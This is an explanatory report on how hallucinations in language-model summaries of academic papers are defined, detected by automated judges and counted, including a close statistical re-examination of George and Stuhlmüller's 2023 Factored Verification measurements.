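# Hallucination rates in language-model summaries of academic papers, and whether self-critique reduces them

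## What counts as a hallucination in a summary of a scientific paper?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers who cannot keep up with new papers use them to get summaries. The summaries read well, but some of their statements have no basis in the papers. Such a statement is usually called a hallucination. Hallucinations in summaries of papers are often slight, such as a result that is slightly overstated or a finding credited to the wrong authors.

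Summarisation tasks differ in what the model is given. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, gave six models one abstract at a time, none longer than 228 words, and in the simplest condition the whole instruction was the word "Summarise". A user can also supply a full paper and ask for a paragraph or a page. At Elicit, a company that makes a research assistant, George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, gave models a question and the abstracts of eight papers, and asked for a summary that answers the question and cites a paper for each claim. In their simplified example, which uses two papers, the question is how creatine affects cognition. The answer first says what the papers suggest overall, then reports that Ling (2009) found better performance on several cognitive tasks and that Benton (2010) found better memory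 in vegetarians but not in people who eat meat. The model has to keep track of which paper reported which finding, so it can attribute a finding to the wrong one, which can't happen when it is given a single abstract.

George and Stuhlmüller call a claim hallucinated if the source material given to the model does not support it, even if another source would. Suppose the source describes how a government implemented a public transport policy, and the summary adds that the policy aimed to address sustainability challenges. Unless the source states that aim, the claim is a hallucination, even though it may well be true.

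A summary can still include some inferences. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, exempts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. If 40 of 80 patients recovered, a summary may say that half did. A claim that the text makes likely but does not imply, as in the transport example, is a hallucination.

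### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is a summary's agreement with its source, and factuality is its agreement with the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, treat faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. They note that some earlier authors took the source itself as the "fact", which made faithfulness and factuality mean the same thing. When the source is wrong, a summary can be factual without being faithful. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, imagine a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary of it with the sentence "water is odorless" would be factual but unfaithful. A summary that accurately repeats a paper's mistaken result is faithful but false.

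A summary can be tested for faithfulness even when its truth is hard to establish. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that a test of factuality needs an outside authority, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial, whereas a test for hallucination needs only the material the model had to work from. This matters especially in science, where a paper may be the only evidence for a new result. Jaaouine and King class the fault they study as unfaithfulness for a related reason, because they assume the models did not learn the abstracts' content in training.

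Researchers disagree about whether a summary should be marked down for adding true information that isn't in the paper. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus in 2020, but favoured tolerating such additions because background knowledge can make a summary better. However, more than 90% of the additions their own systems made were wrong, though those systems are now outdated. Bao and colleagues label an addition "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome it, "questionable" if people would disagree over whether it is a hallucination, and "unwanted" otherwise.

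The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on which labels are counted. On the deliberately hard passages in that benchmark, 49% of summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, contained at least one unwanted hallucination. For the same summaries, the rate rises to 62% when questionable cases are included, and to 84% when benign ones are included as well.

The strict definition is easier to justify for papers than for news. A summary with citations usually attributes its claims to a source. A sentence saying that Benton found an effect of creatine is therefore a claim about Benton's paper. If the paper contains no such finding, the sentence misinforms the reader even if creatine does have that effect.

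Researchers also divide hallucinations into two types, intrinsic and extrinsic. In the survey by Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the source gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, a summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, though the source does not mention China. A checker can identify a contradiction by comparing the summary with a particular sentence of the source, but has to search the whole source to establish that an addition is unsupported.

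Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. Maynez and colleagues, who used the terms before the survey, call a hallucination intrinsic if the model builds it from material in the document, whether or not the document contradicts it. One of their systems wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" after reading an article that mentions Khan and the mayoralty but leaves open whether Khan had ever been mayor. This error is intrinsic by their definition but extrinsic by the survey's. Bang and colleagues later used "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" for anything the input contradicts or fails to support, so nearly every error described in this section becomes intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses these newer definitions. An "intrinsic hallucination rate" in a recent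 paper may therefore cover only contradictions or all unsupported claims, depending on the paper's definition.

### Subtle errors in summaries of papers

George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred claims by hand. Many were wrong in ways they thought they would probably have missed if a model had not first critiqued each claim. They list four kinds of error, and two invented abstracts can illustrate all four. In the first, Okafor (2018) reports that pupils at one school slept about 20 minutes longer after it moved its first lesson from eight o'clock to nine. In the second, Lindqvist (2020) reports that pupils who sleep less get lower marks in mathematics, and mentions testing whether afternoon naps help but doesn't give the result.

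A summary might state that later starts lengthen sleep and cite both papers. Only Okafor's abstract backs the claim, so the second citation is false support and makes the finding look replicated. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error, made when scientists questioned a small open model about their own papers. The model had four papers to work from, but it described "a central theme in all three papers" and referred to content found only in the fourth.

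A summary might also exaggerate, for example by saying that later starts greatly lengthen teenagers' sleep when Okafor found a gain of 20 minutes at one school. It can overstate the strength of an effect or the range of people it covers, or use too strong a verb. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes an automated pipeline for medical reviews whose checker looks for wordings such as "caused" where the study only observed an association, and "all patients with cancer" where it covered one type of breast cancer. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts faulty citations into nine kinds and gives the example of a finding about Twitter that is cited as a finding about all social media. Exaggeration can remain even when cruder errors are gone. In five AI-written papers that people audited for *ScientistCrew* (2026), the numbers were almost always right, and the remaining fault was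 that claims were stated too broadly.

The third kind confuses a study's purpose with its outcome. For example, a summary might say "Lindqvist (2020) found that afternoon naps raise marks" when Lindqvist only set out to test whether they do. One of the scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues had a similar problem when he or she asked about experimental results and the model gave the design goals instead. The error is hard to notice because the model described the goals accurately.

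Finally, a summary can link independent findings, as in "Later starts lengthen sleep and so raise marks in mathematics." An abstract supports each half of that sentence, but neither paper studied the link, which the model added. The taxonomy in *HalluPeer* (2026), for errors in peer reviews, calls this false concatenation. The one in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), for summaries of financial texts, distinguishes merging claims from inventing a causal link.

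A real case of the third kind appears in a critique that GPT-4 wrote for George and Stuhlmüller. A summary about hospital waiting times stated that Propper (2002) had found that GP fundholders (British family doctors who held budgets for buying some hospital care) were able to secure shorter waits for their patients. According to the critique, the abstract presents this as the question under investigation and does not give the result. The model had only the abstract, so the sentence was a guess stated as a finding. The full paper presumably gives the result, which could even match the summary, so the same sentence might have been faithful if the model had received the full paper.

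The same GPT-4 critique also objects to a sentence about Giuntella (2015). The sentence accurately reports that immigration reduced waits for outpatient referrals, but then adds that policies affecting population can change waiting times "and thus healthcare costs". According to the critique, this inference might be reasonable, but the abstract doesn't directly support it. Both sentences state a finding and follow it with "suggesting that", and a reader in a hurry will take the second half as the paper's conclusion.

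### Invented references and omissions

Much of the public discussion of AI and scientific papers concerns a different fault, references to works that do not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in four large collections of preprints and journal articles. They counted references whose titles matched nothing in the scholarly databases, then subtracted the pre-chatbot rate of such mismatches. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, based on the trend through August extended to the rest of the year.

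Readers can check whether a paper exists by looking it up. A model that summarises papers it has been given has little need to invent one, and more typically cites a real paper for something the paper does not contain. Zhao and colleagues describe this fault as more prevalent and harder to detect than invented papers, although their audit does not measure it. People make the same error, so a summary written by a person is not necessarily faithful either. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of the medical literature that estimated a total error rate of 25.4% in how authors represent the works they cite.

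Omission is also a separate fault. Martin-Boyle and colleagues distinguish incorrect answers from incomplete ones because an answer can have one fault without the other, and the remedies differ. In one of their cases, the model correctly listed the four measurements engineers had made on a set of microphones but left out the calibration settings and test conditions. The experts thought the answer would mislead because the performance figures depend on those details, but it contained no false statement, so it would not be counted as a hallucination.

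A workable rule is that an omission counts as a hallucination if it changes the meaning of a sentence that stays in the summary. A summary that leaves out a trial's side effects altogether is incomplete. But if it shortens "the drug shrank tumours in mice" to "the drug shrank tumours", the claim becomes broader than the reported finding, and the source no longer supports it. *From Tokens to Semantics* lists the omission of qualifiers among its ten types of hallucination.

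### The units of a rate

Even with a fixed definition, there are at least three ways to state how often a model hallucinates. For example, suppose a model writes ten summaries with eight claims each, or 80 claims in all. Seven summaries have no unsupported claims, two have one each, and one has six, for a total of eight unsupported claims.

| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | 8 of 80 claims | 10% |
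| Per summary | 8 claims over 10 summaries | 0.8 |
| Share of summaries with at least one | 3 of 10 summaries | 30% |

All three figures are correct, but they depend on different things. If the same eight errors were spread over eight summaries, one in each, the share of summaries with at least one error would rise to 80%, while the rates per claim and per summary would not change. If every summary were twice as long but had no more errors, the rate per claim would halve to 5% and the other two would not change. George and Stuhlmüller report the number of errors per summary and the share of summaries with at least one; Bao and colleagues report the share. A rate of "0.8" in one study and "10%" in another may therefore describe identical performance.

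The hallucination rate also depends on how much text counts as one claim. George and Stuhlmüller count each sentence in their summaries of papers as one claim, while other counts break sentences into short factual statements. The sentence about Benton and creatine contains two such statements, one on vegetarians and one on people who eat meat. If only the second were wrong, counting by sentence would give one unsupported claim out of one, and counting by statement would give one out of two. If both were wrong, counting by sentence would still give one unsupported claim, but counting by statement would give two, so the choice also affects the number of hallucinations per summary. The share of summaries with at least one hallucination stays the same, provided that the judge, whether a person or a program, is equally strict with sentences and statements.

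## How does a program decide whether a claim is supported?

Checking a summary against its sources by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a judge, a program that takes a source and a claim and returns a verdict on whether the source supports the claim. Some judges are general language models prompted to do this. Others are much smaller models trained only for this task.

### Factored Verification

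George and Stuhlmüller first prompt a language model to list all the claims in a summary. Then, in a separate prompt for each claim, they give the model the source and the claim and ask whether the source supports it. The model therefore checks each claim without seeing the rest of the summary.

The result for each claim is a probability. Before a language model produces a word, it computes how likely each possible next word is. For GPT-4, George and Stuhlmüller wrote the prompt so that the next word should be "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as the result. These probabilities were not available for ChatGPT, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, so they asked it to reason in writing, with quotations from the source, and then answer yes or no, which they counted as 1 or 0.

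The program then multiplies the results:

P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

The product estimates the chance that the source supports every claim in the summary. If it falls below a threshold, the program should flag the summary as hallucinated. George and Stuhlmüller set the threshold with 1,000 practice items, using the average product for faithful and for hallucinated summaries. They print the inequality backwards, so a summary counts as hallucinated when the product is above the threshold. This must be an error in the text, because a detector built that way would have been wrong about three times out of four in their test.

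Suppose a summary has ten claims and each scores 0.95. The product is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. Five such claims would give 0.77, and twenty would give 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would pass a summary with thirteen such claims and flag one with fourteen.

Part of that decline is correct, because a longer summary has more chances to go wrong. But the multiplication assumes that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others, an assumption George and Stuhlmüller make for simplicity. Errors can cluster, for example when a model mixes up two papers and gets every sentence about them wrong, and the product then underestimates the chance that a long summary has no errors. If the errors in the ten-claim example always came together, that chance would be 0.95 rather than 0.60.

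A judge's tendency to score low compounds in a similar way. If it never gives more than 0.95, even to a sentence copied from the source, every extra claim lowers the overall score. The product also doesn't show which claims are doubtful. One claim at 0.60 and nine at 1.00 give about the same product as ten claims at 0.95, but only in the first case is there a particular sentence for a reader to check.

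For summaries of papers, George and Stuhlmüller simplified the procedure to save computing. The program treats each sentence as one claim and checks only sentences with citations, which is almost all of them. The model sees only the abstracts that the sentence cites, so a finding credited to the wrong paper fails the check even if another of the eight abstracts reports it. They prompt the model to write a critique before its verdict and to answer "No" if the support is only partial. The number of hallucinations per summary is a count of the sentences that fail, which requires no multiplication, so the independence assumption doesn't affect it.

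### A test on planted errors

George and Stuhlmüller needed summaries with known errors to find out how often the detector is right. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had built such a collection in *HaluEval* from 10,000 CNN and Daily Mail news articles, each with an existing summary. They had ChatGPT write two false but plausible versions of each summary and then pick the more convincing one. In the test, a judge sees an article with either the original summary or the false one and decides whether the summary contains a hallucination, so guessing would be right half the time.

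George and Stuhlmüller ran their method on 4,000 items and compared it with two simpler prompts that judge the whole summary at once. One gives the model a few worked examples (few-shot prompting), and the other asks it to reason in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting).

| Judge | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Factored Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 75.5% | 76.2% |
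| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 58.5% | 61.2% | 71.2% |

Splitting the summary raised GPT-4's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting by 0.7 percentage points. With 4,000 items, chance can move each score about 1.3 points up or down, so this is not a clear gain. ChatGPT gained ten points, far more than chance would explain. ChatGPT's two lower scores come from Li and colleagues, but George and Stuhlmüller got 59.9% when they repeated the few-shot test on their own sample, so the samples seem comparable.

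ChatGPT's gain seems to come from using separate prompts. When George and Stuhlmüller asked it to list and verify the claims in a single response, it scored 63.3%, about the same as with chain-of-thought prompting.

GPT-4's score of 30.9% is far below what guessing would give. George and Stuhlmüller copied the few-shot prompt from Li and colleagues and suspect that the prompt has peculiar limitations. The same code gave a normal score for ChatGPT, which makes a programming error less likely. The 45-point difference between 30.9% and 76.2% therefore does not measure the effect of splitting.

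### HHEM and FaithJudge

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is a classifier that compares a summary with its source. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection and other AI services, trained it and uses it for a public leaderboard of models' hallucination rates. HHEM produces a score from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support), without reasons, and a score under 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Its main advantage for the leaderboard is that it can score thousands of summaries cheaply.

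FaithBench, a benchmark by Bao and colleagues, tests such detectors against human labels. It contains 750 summaries, written by ten models from 75 short passages. Bao and colleagues picked passages on which five popular detectors, including an open version of HHEM, often disagreed. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's sensitivity (the share of hallucinated summaries it flags) and specificity (the share of faithful summaries it passes). Guessing gives 50%, the open HHEM scored 52.0%, and the best detector scored 62.3%. Most of the detectors' mistakes were missed hallucinations of the "unwanted" kind.

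These scores understate how well the detectors work on ordinary summaries, because the passages were deliberately hard. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) also tested the open HHEM on three other human-labeled collections, where its balanced accuracy ranged from 64% to 77%.

The leaderboard also uses a stronger, commercial version. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the two versions on news summaries from a collection called RAGTruth. The commercial version caught at least 76% of the hallucinated summaries at every source length, while the open one never caught more than 38%. We therefore can't assume that the open version's poor result on FaithBench applies to the leaderboard. However, the comparison is Vectara's own and doesn't include FaithBench.

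Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, a language model prompted with examples of human judgement. For each summary it judges, the prompt includes other models' summaries of the same passage, with the hallucinations people marked in them and the labels they chose. On FaithBench, the prompt contains nine labelled summaries, and FaithJudge judges the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% for the same model without the examples.

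FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, missing almost a fifth, and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. Its balanced accuracy of 84.0% excludes summaries that people had labelled benign or questionable. When Tamber and colleagues counted those as hallucinated too, the figure fell to 77.6%.

FaithJudge flagged two changes in a summary of a news story about a chemical plant. The story calls the chemical "reportedly carcinogenic" and mentions "no reports" of casualties in an earlier explosion, while the summary says the chemical is carcinogenic and the explosion caused no casualties. These changes resemble the exaggerations in summaries of papers. But the method needs human labels for other summaries of the same source, so it suits a fixed benchmark and is little help to someone who has just asked for a summary of new papers.

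Results were mixed on whether splitting a summary into claims helps. In the study by Tamber and colleagues, the open version of HHEM rose from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench when it checked short claims one by one. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, averaged 73.0% across four collections when it checked a list of claims, compared with 77.4% with the best prompt for judging the whole summary. However, GPT-4o received the whole list in a single prompt, an approach that had worked less well than separate prompts for ChatGPT on HaluEval. Splitting seems to help weak judges most and may not help strong ones.

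### Judges on scientific text

FaithBench and HaluEval contain no scientific papers. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages from SciFact, a human-labeled collection. The judges were GPT-4o; AttrScore, a small model trained to check citations; DeBERTa-NLI, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another; the checker built into OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from the literature; and RAGAS, a method that breaks an answer into claims.

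| Judge | Supported claims it passed | Unsupported claims it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

No judge did well in both columns. AttrScore missed almost half of the unsupported claims, and the other four rejected at least half of the supported ones. Yet the judges differ less in ability than the table suggests. Given one supported and one unsupported claim at random, AttrScore scores the supported claim higher 88% of the time, GPT-4o 87%, and DeBERTa-NLI 90%. These three rank claims about equally well but use different cutoffs for calling a claim supported.

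The measured rate depends heavily on how strict the judge is. Goo and colleagues ran all five judges on the same answers, written by four open models with citations to papers. The most lenient judge marked about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked 14% to 18%. The judges also flagged different sentences. In a sample of 300 checked by three of them, 60% to 80% of the citations that one judge flagged had passed another.

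Goo and colleagues attribute much of the higher rate to strict judges rejecting sound citations. That is plausible, but the SciFact figures can't be used to work out how much, because a judge's error rate on one kind of text may not hold for another. DeBERTa-NLI rejected three quarters of the supported claims in SciFact but at most 18% of all the citations in the models' answers, so it must be far less strict with the models' sentences. This may be because models keep closer to the wording of their sources.

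A threshold has the same weakness. Goo and colleagues set one so that AttrScore would catch 90% of wrong citations in a collection where the wrong passages came from elsewhere in the same paper and were easy to reject. The same threshold caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passage is on the right topic but doesn't back the claim. They recommend setting the threshold with human-labelled examples from the text that the judge will check. The threshold for Factored Verification came from errors planted in news summaries, so it would need to be reset this way before anyone used it to flag whole summaries of papers.

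Other tests on scientific and medical text also gave uneven results. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, scores from text-inference classifiers had almost no correlation (−0.06) with people's ratings of unsupported claims. *Sci-Surf* (2026) used a DeepSeek reasoning model to compare digests of papers with the full texts, and three people rated 90 of the digests by the same rules. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the people's ratings, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.45, where 1 is complete agreement. This level of agreement is useful for comparing systems but too low to settle whether a particular digest is faithful.

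The best result comes from *ScientistCrew*, whose system for writing papers includes two model-based auditors, one for citations and one for claims. The test papers contained planted errors, such as a citation of the wrong paper or a claim that a result from one dataset held for two. The auditors caught every planted error in all three runs. They raised no false alarms on the untouched citations and two on the untouched claims. Both of these concerned explanations supported in the paper by argument rather than measurement, so the objections might have been reasonable.

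These errors are much closer than HaluEval's to the subtle faults in real summaries, and the result suggests that judges have improved a great deal since 2023. But whoever plants an error knows it is an error, while natural errors include many borderline cases on which people also disagree.

### Are the human labels sound?

All these accuracy figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct. When George and Stuhlmüller asked contractors without specialist knowledge to check academic claims, the contractors agreed only 38% of the time on which were unsupported. George and Stuhlmüller relied on GPT-4's critiques for their own check and rejected about a third of its flags.

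Experts disagree too. Most of the eleven people who labelled FaithBench were specialists in hallucination detection. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Bao and colleagues found that the annotators scored 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from those with unwanted hallucinations, and 0.58 when questionable cases were counted as a separate class. These scores overstate how well the annotators agreed independently, because they had first discussed their disagreements. Before that discussion, agreement was as low as 0 in some cases.

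Annotators may also agree with each other and still be too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators often accept a summary when most of it is right. Many collections hold only one label per summary, which makes this hard to check directly, so they had five open models judge every sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful) and combined the results using either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict definition and is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with one unfaithful sentence out of three scores 0.67.

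Zhang and colleagues then measured how closely each score correlated with the existing labels. They proved that if annotators follow the strict rule and the models judge sentences accurately enough, the minimum must correlate better with the labels than the mean does. So if the models are accurate enough but the mean does at least as well, the annotators are not following the rule.

They applied this test to four collections. The mean did better for all five models on HaluEval and on a set consisting mostly of answers to questions. With the largest model, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two collections, the mean did better for only three of the five models. One of these collections, DiverSumm, is the most relevant to this report, since about two fifths of its summaries are of scientific papers. Most of the differences on DiverSumm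 were within the margin of error, but a simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows that the two correlations could be equal even if 40% of DiverSumm's labels came from averaging.

The evidence for averaging is weaker than it first appears. Li and colleagues treated the original news summaries in HaluEval as faithful without having annotators label them, so the result on HaluEval is not evidence of how annotators think. Several of the other labels come from projects in which people marked individual errors, and a summary with any marked error counted as unfaithful. These annotators could overlook an error, but they had no overall impression to average.

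The proof also depends on the accuracy of the models, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from only 25 summaries per collection. They write that the whole margin of error lies within the permitted limit for every model, but in their own figures part of it falls outside the limit for all five models on one collection and for three of the five on another.

The evidence that the labels miss real errors is stronger. Zhang and colleagues found that all five models had flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection, with 7% for DiverSumm and 14% for HaluEval. One of the researchers read up to 25 of these summaries from each collection and checked the sentences that all five models had flagged. The source did not support 24 of the 27 sentences from HaluEval, 22 of 28 from the question-answering set, 10 of 13 from a set of news summaries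 and 5 of 10 from DiverSumm. Some of these errors were trivial, such as leftover website text inviting readers to click for more football news, but others were substantive, such as a summary that put Barcelona six points clear when the source had the team six games from the title.

Labels for single sentences can also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 10,000 sentences that people had labelled individually, splitting each into about five short statements. All five models flagged an unsupported statement in 14% of the sentences labelled faithful in one collection and 10% in the other. A manual check of ten of these sentences from each collection confirmed errors in four and five, respectively. One sentence with a confirmed error presented certain concentrations as generally valid, although the source limited them to two laboratory systems.

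A strict judge loses a point whenever it finds an error that the annotators missed, so its score understates its accuracy. If the sample from HaluEval is typical, about one in eight of the dataset's "faithful" summaries contains an unsupported sentence, and a flawless judge would score at most about 94%. A lenient judge that missed the same errors as the annotators could score higher.

Some sentences are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another, and *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) proposes a separate "ambiguous" label for them. In the invented example of the school that moved its first lesson to nine o'clock, a summary might say that the change "improved" pupils' sleep. The abstract supports this if "improved" means they slept longer, but not if it means they slept better. With only two labels, a judge and an annotator who read the word differently will disagree, and the test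 will count the disagreement as the judge's mistake.

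## What did the first measurement find, and how far can its rates be trusted?

George and Stuhlmüller used their judge to make the first measurement of how often models hallucinate when they summarise several papers at once. They published it in November 2023, and the four models they tested are long out of date, so the rates are now only of historical interest. But newer studies also have to turn a judge's verdicts into a rate, and this study's appendix has enough detail to check how well it did so.

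### The task and the reported rates

George and Stuhlmüller took the questions and abstracts from Elicit's own search engine, using 200 anonymised queries and eight top results for each. They prompted the model to leave out findings that were only loosely relevant and to use "varied and engaging language". The last instruction may have encouraged embellishment, but they didn't test another wording, so its effect is unknown.

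The reported rate is the average number of sentences per unrevised summary that the judge flagged as unsupported by the abstracts they cite.

| Model | Reported rate per summary | Adjusted rate per summary | Summaries with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.93 | 0.62 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 63.25% |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.55 | 83% |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 | 1.57 | 87% |

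The adjusted rate is two-thirds of the reported rate. The last column is unadjusted, and multiplying it by two-thirds would be wrong because a summary drops out of the count only if all its flags are false. Claude 2's flagged summaries had 2.8 flags each on average, so most of them would probably stay in.

George and Stuhlmüller don't report how many sentences the summaries had, so the rates per sentence are unknown.

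### The two-thirds adjustment

Because the method had made many mistakes on HaluEval, George and Stuhlmüller checked GPT-4's verdicts on about a hundred claims from the summaries. They agreed with every "supported" verdict, but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. Their best guess was therefore that two-thirds of the reported hallucinations were real, and they scaled the rates for all four models by that factor.

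The 66% is an estimate of the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The sample is small, and we don't know how many of the hundred claims GPT-4 had flagged. If it had flagged 50, and 33 of those were unsupported, the 95% confidence interval would be 52% to 78%, using a standard small-sample method that adds two successes and two failures to the data. GPT-4's adjusted rate could then be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98 per summary. If GPT-4 had flagged only 30 claims, the confidence interval would be about 49% to 81%.

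The audit also can't rule out that the judge undercounted hallucinations, despite the perfect agreement on "supported" verdicts. If the other 50 claims in the audit contained no errors, the judge could still be wrong about as many as 6% of the claims it passes, by the usual rule of thumb of three divided by the sample size. Suppose GPT-4's summaries had ten cited sentences each. The judge flagged an average of 1.26 per summary, so it would have passed 8.74, and 6% of those is 0.52 missed hallucinations. Adding these to the adjusted rate of 0.84 gives 1.36 per summary, which is more than the reported rate of 1.26.

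In a post on Elicit's website, George and Stuhlmüller write that the people who checked the claims initially missed over half of the true hallucinations, and found them only after looking at the model's reasoning. When GPT-4 flags a claim, its critique shows the checker where the supposed problem is, but the checker gets no such help when GPT-4 passes a claim. A person who misses half of all errors without help will therefore agree with many of GPT-4's wrong "supported" verdicts.

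More recent audits have also found that many flags are false. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flags confirmed 284 (47%) as true hallucinations. Another 235 were the checker's mistakes, and the rest involved differences between sources or versions. Items flagged in all four experimental conditions were true hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in only one.

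*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports something similar for Lynx, a model built to detect hallucinations. Lynx's precision ranged from 0.36 to 0.57 across versions of the assistant, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers. The researchers had GPT-5 re-read every answer Lynx had failed, and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions. If precision can vary this much between versions of one assistant, we shouldn't expect a single figure to fit four different models.

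### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

The two-thirds rule is a special case of a more general correction. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of supported ones (its specificity), and that 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. The judge flags 90 of those, plus 45 of the 900 supported claims. That makes 135 flags, so the reported rate is 13.5% although the true rate is 10%. In general:

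reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

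The denominator measures how much better the judge is than chance. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags supported and unsupported claims equally often, in which case the formula would divide by zero. A small denominator magnifies errors in the reported rate. For AttrScore, the lenient judge in the SciFact test, the denominator would be 0.54 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.44, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would become 2.3 points in the corrected rate.

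The same correction can be written in terms of precision:

true rate = reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × share of passed claims that are unsupported

In the example, the precision is 90 out of 135, or two-thirds, and 10 of the 865 passed claims are unsupported. The first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.01, which again gives 10%. George and Stuhlmüller found no unsupported claims among those the judge had passed, so their second term is zero and they only need to multiply the flagged share by two-thirds. This version is easier to use for rates per summary, because it doesn't require the number of claims in each summary.

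Both versions are exact if all the inputs come from the claims being measured. They differ when someone applies the judge's error rates from one set of claims to another, because precision depends on how common hallucinations are. The table below shows how the same judge, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, scores three models that each write 1,000 claims.

| Truly unsupported claims | Flags | Precision | Two-thirds of the flags |
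|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 27% | 45 |
| 100 | 135 | 67% | 90 |
| 200 | 220 | 82% | 147 |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but most of its flags are false alarms for the most faithful model and correct for the least faithful one. The two-thirds rule gives more than double the true rate for the most faithful model and about a quarter less than the true rate for the least faithful, so a tenfold difference between them looks about threefold. The formula with sensitivity and specificity gives the true rate in every row.

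Lee and colleagues showed this in a simulation that kept the judge's error rates fixed and varied how many of the human-labelled answers were correct. The precision-based estimate became biased as soon as the labelled answers differed in accuracy from the answers being measured, while the estimate from sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased.

However, precision-based estimates do better when the labelled claims are a random sample of the claims being measured. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared several methods under that condition. One method uses the labelled sample to estimate what share of flagged items and what share of passed items are really positive, then applies those shares to the rest. It was less biased in small samples than the sensitivity and specificity formula and had narrower confidence intervals. So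 George and Stuhlmüller's approach is reasonable for a single model with its own random audit, but using one factor for four models is a problem.

### Which model hallucinated least?

The appendix shows that whether ChatGPT hallucinated less than GPT-4 depends on the judge. In the headline figures it did, although GPT-4 is a much stronger model. The figures below give the flags per summary before revision and, in brackets, the share of summaries with at least one flag.

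| Judge | ChatGPT's summaries | GPT-4's summaries | Claude 2's summaries | Claude Instant's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (51%) | 1.55 (69.5%) | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT | 0.97 (57%) | 0.84 (48%) | 2.32 (83%) | 2.35 (87%) |

GPT-4's summaries have far more flags than ChatGPT's when GPT-4 is the judge (a gap of 0.66), but slightly fewer when ChatGPT is the judge (a gap of 0.13). With 200 summaries per model, and assuming the flags are independent of each other, chance could produce a gap of about 0.2. Chance could therefore explain the gap under ChatGPT, but not the much larger one under GPT-4.

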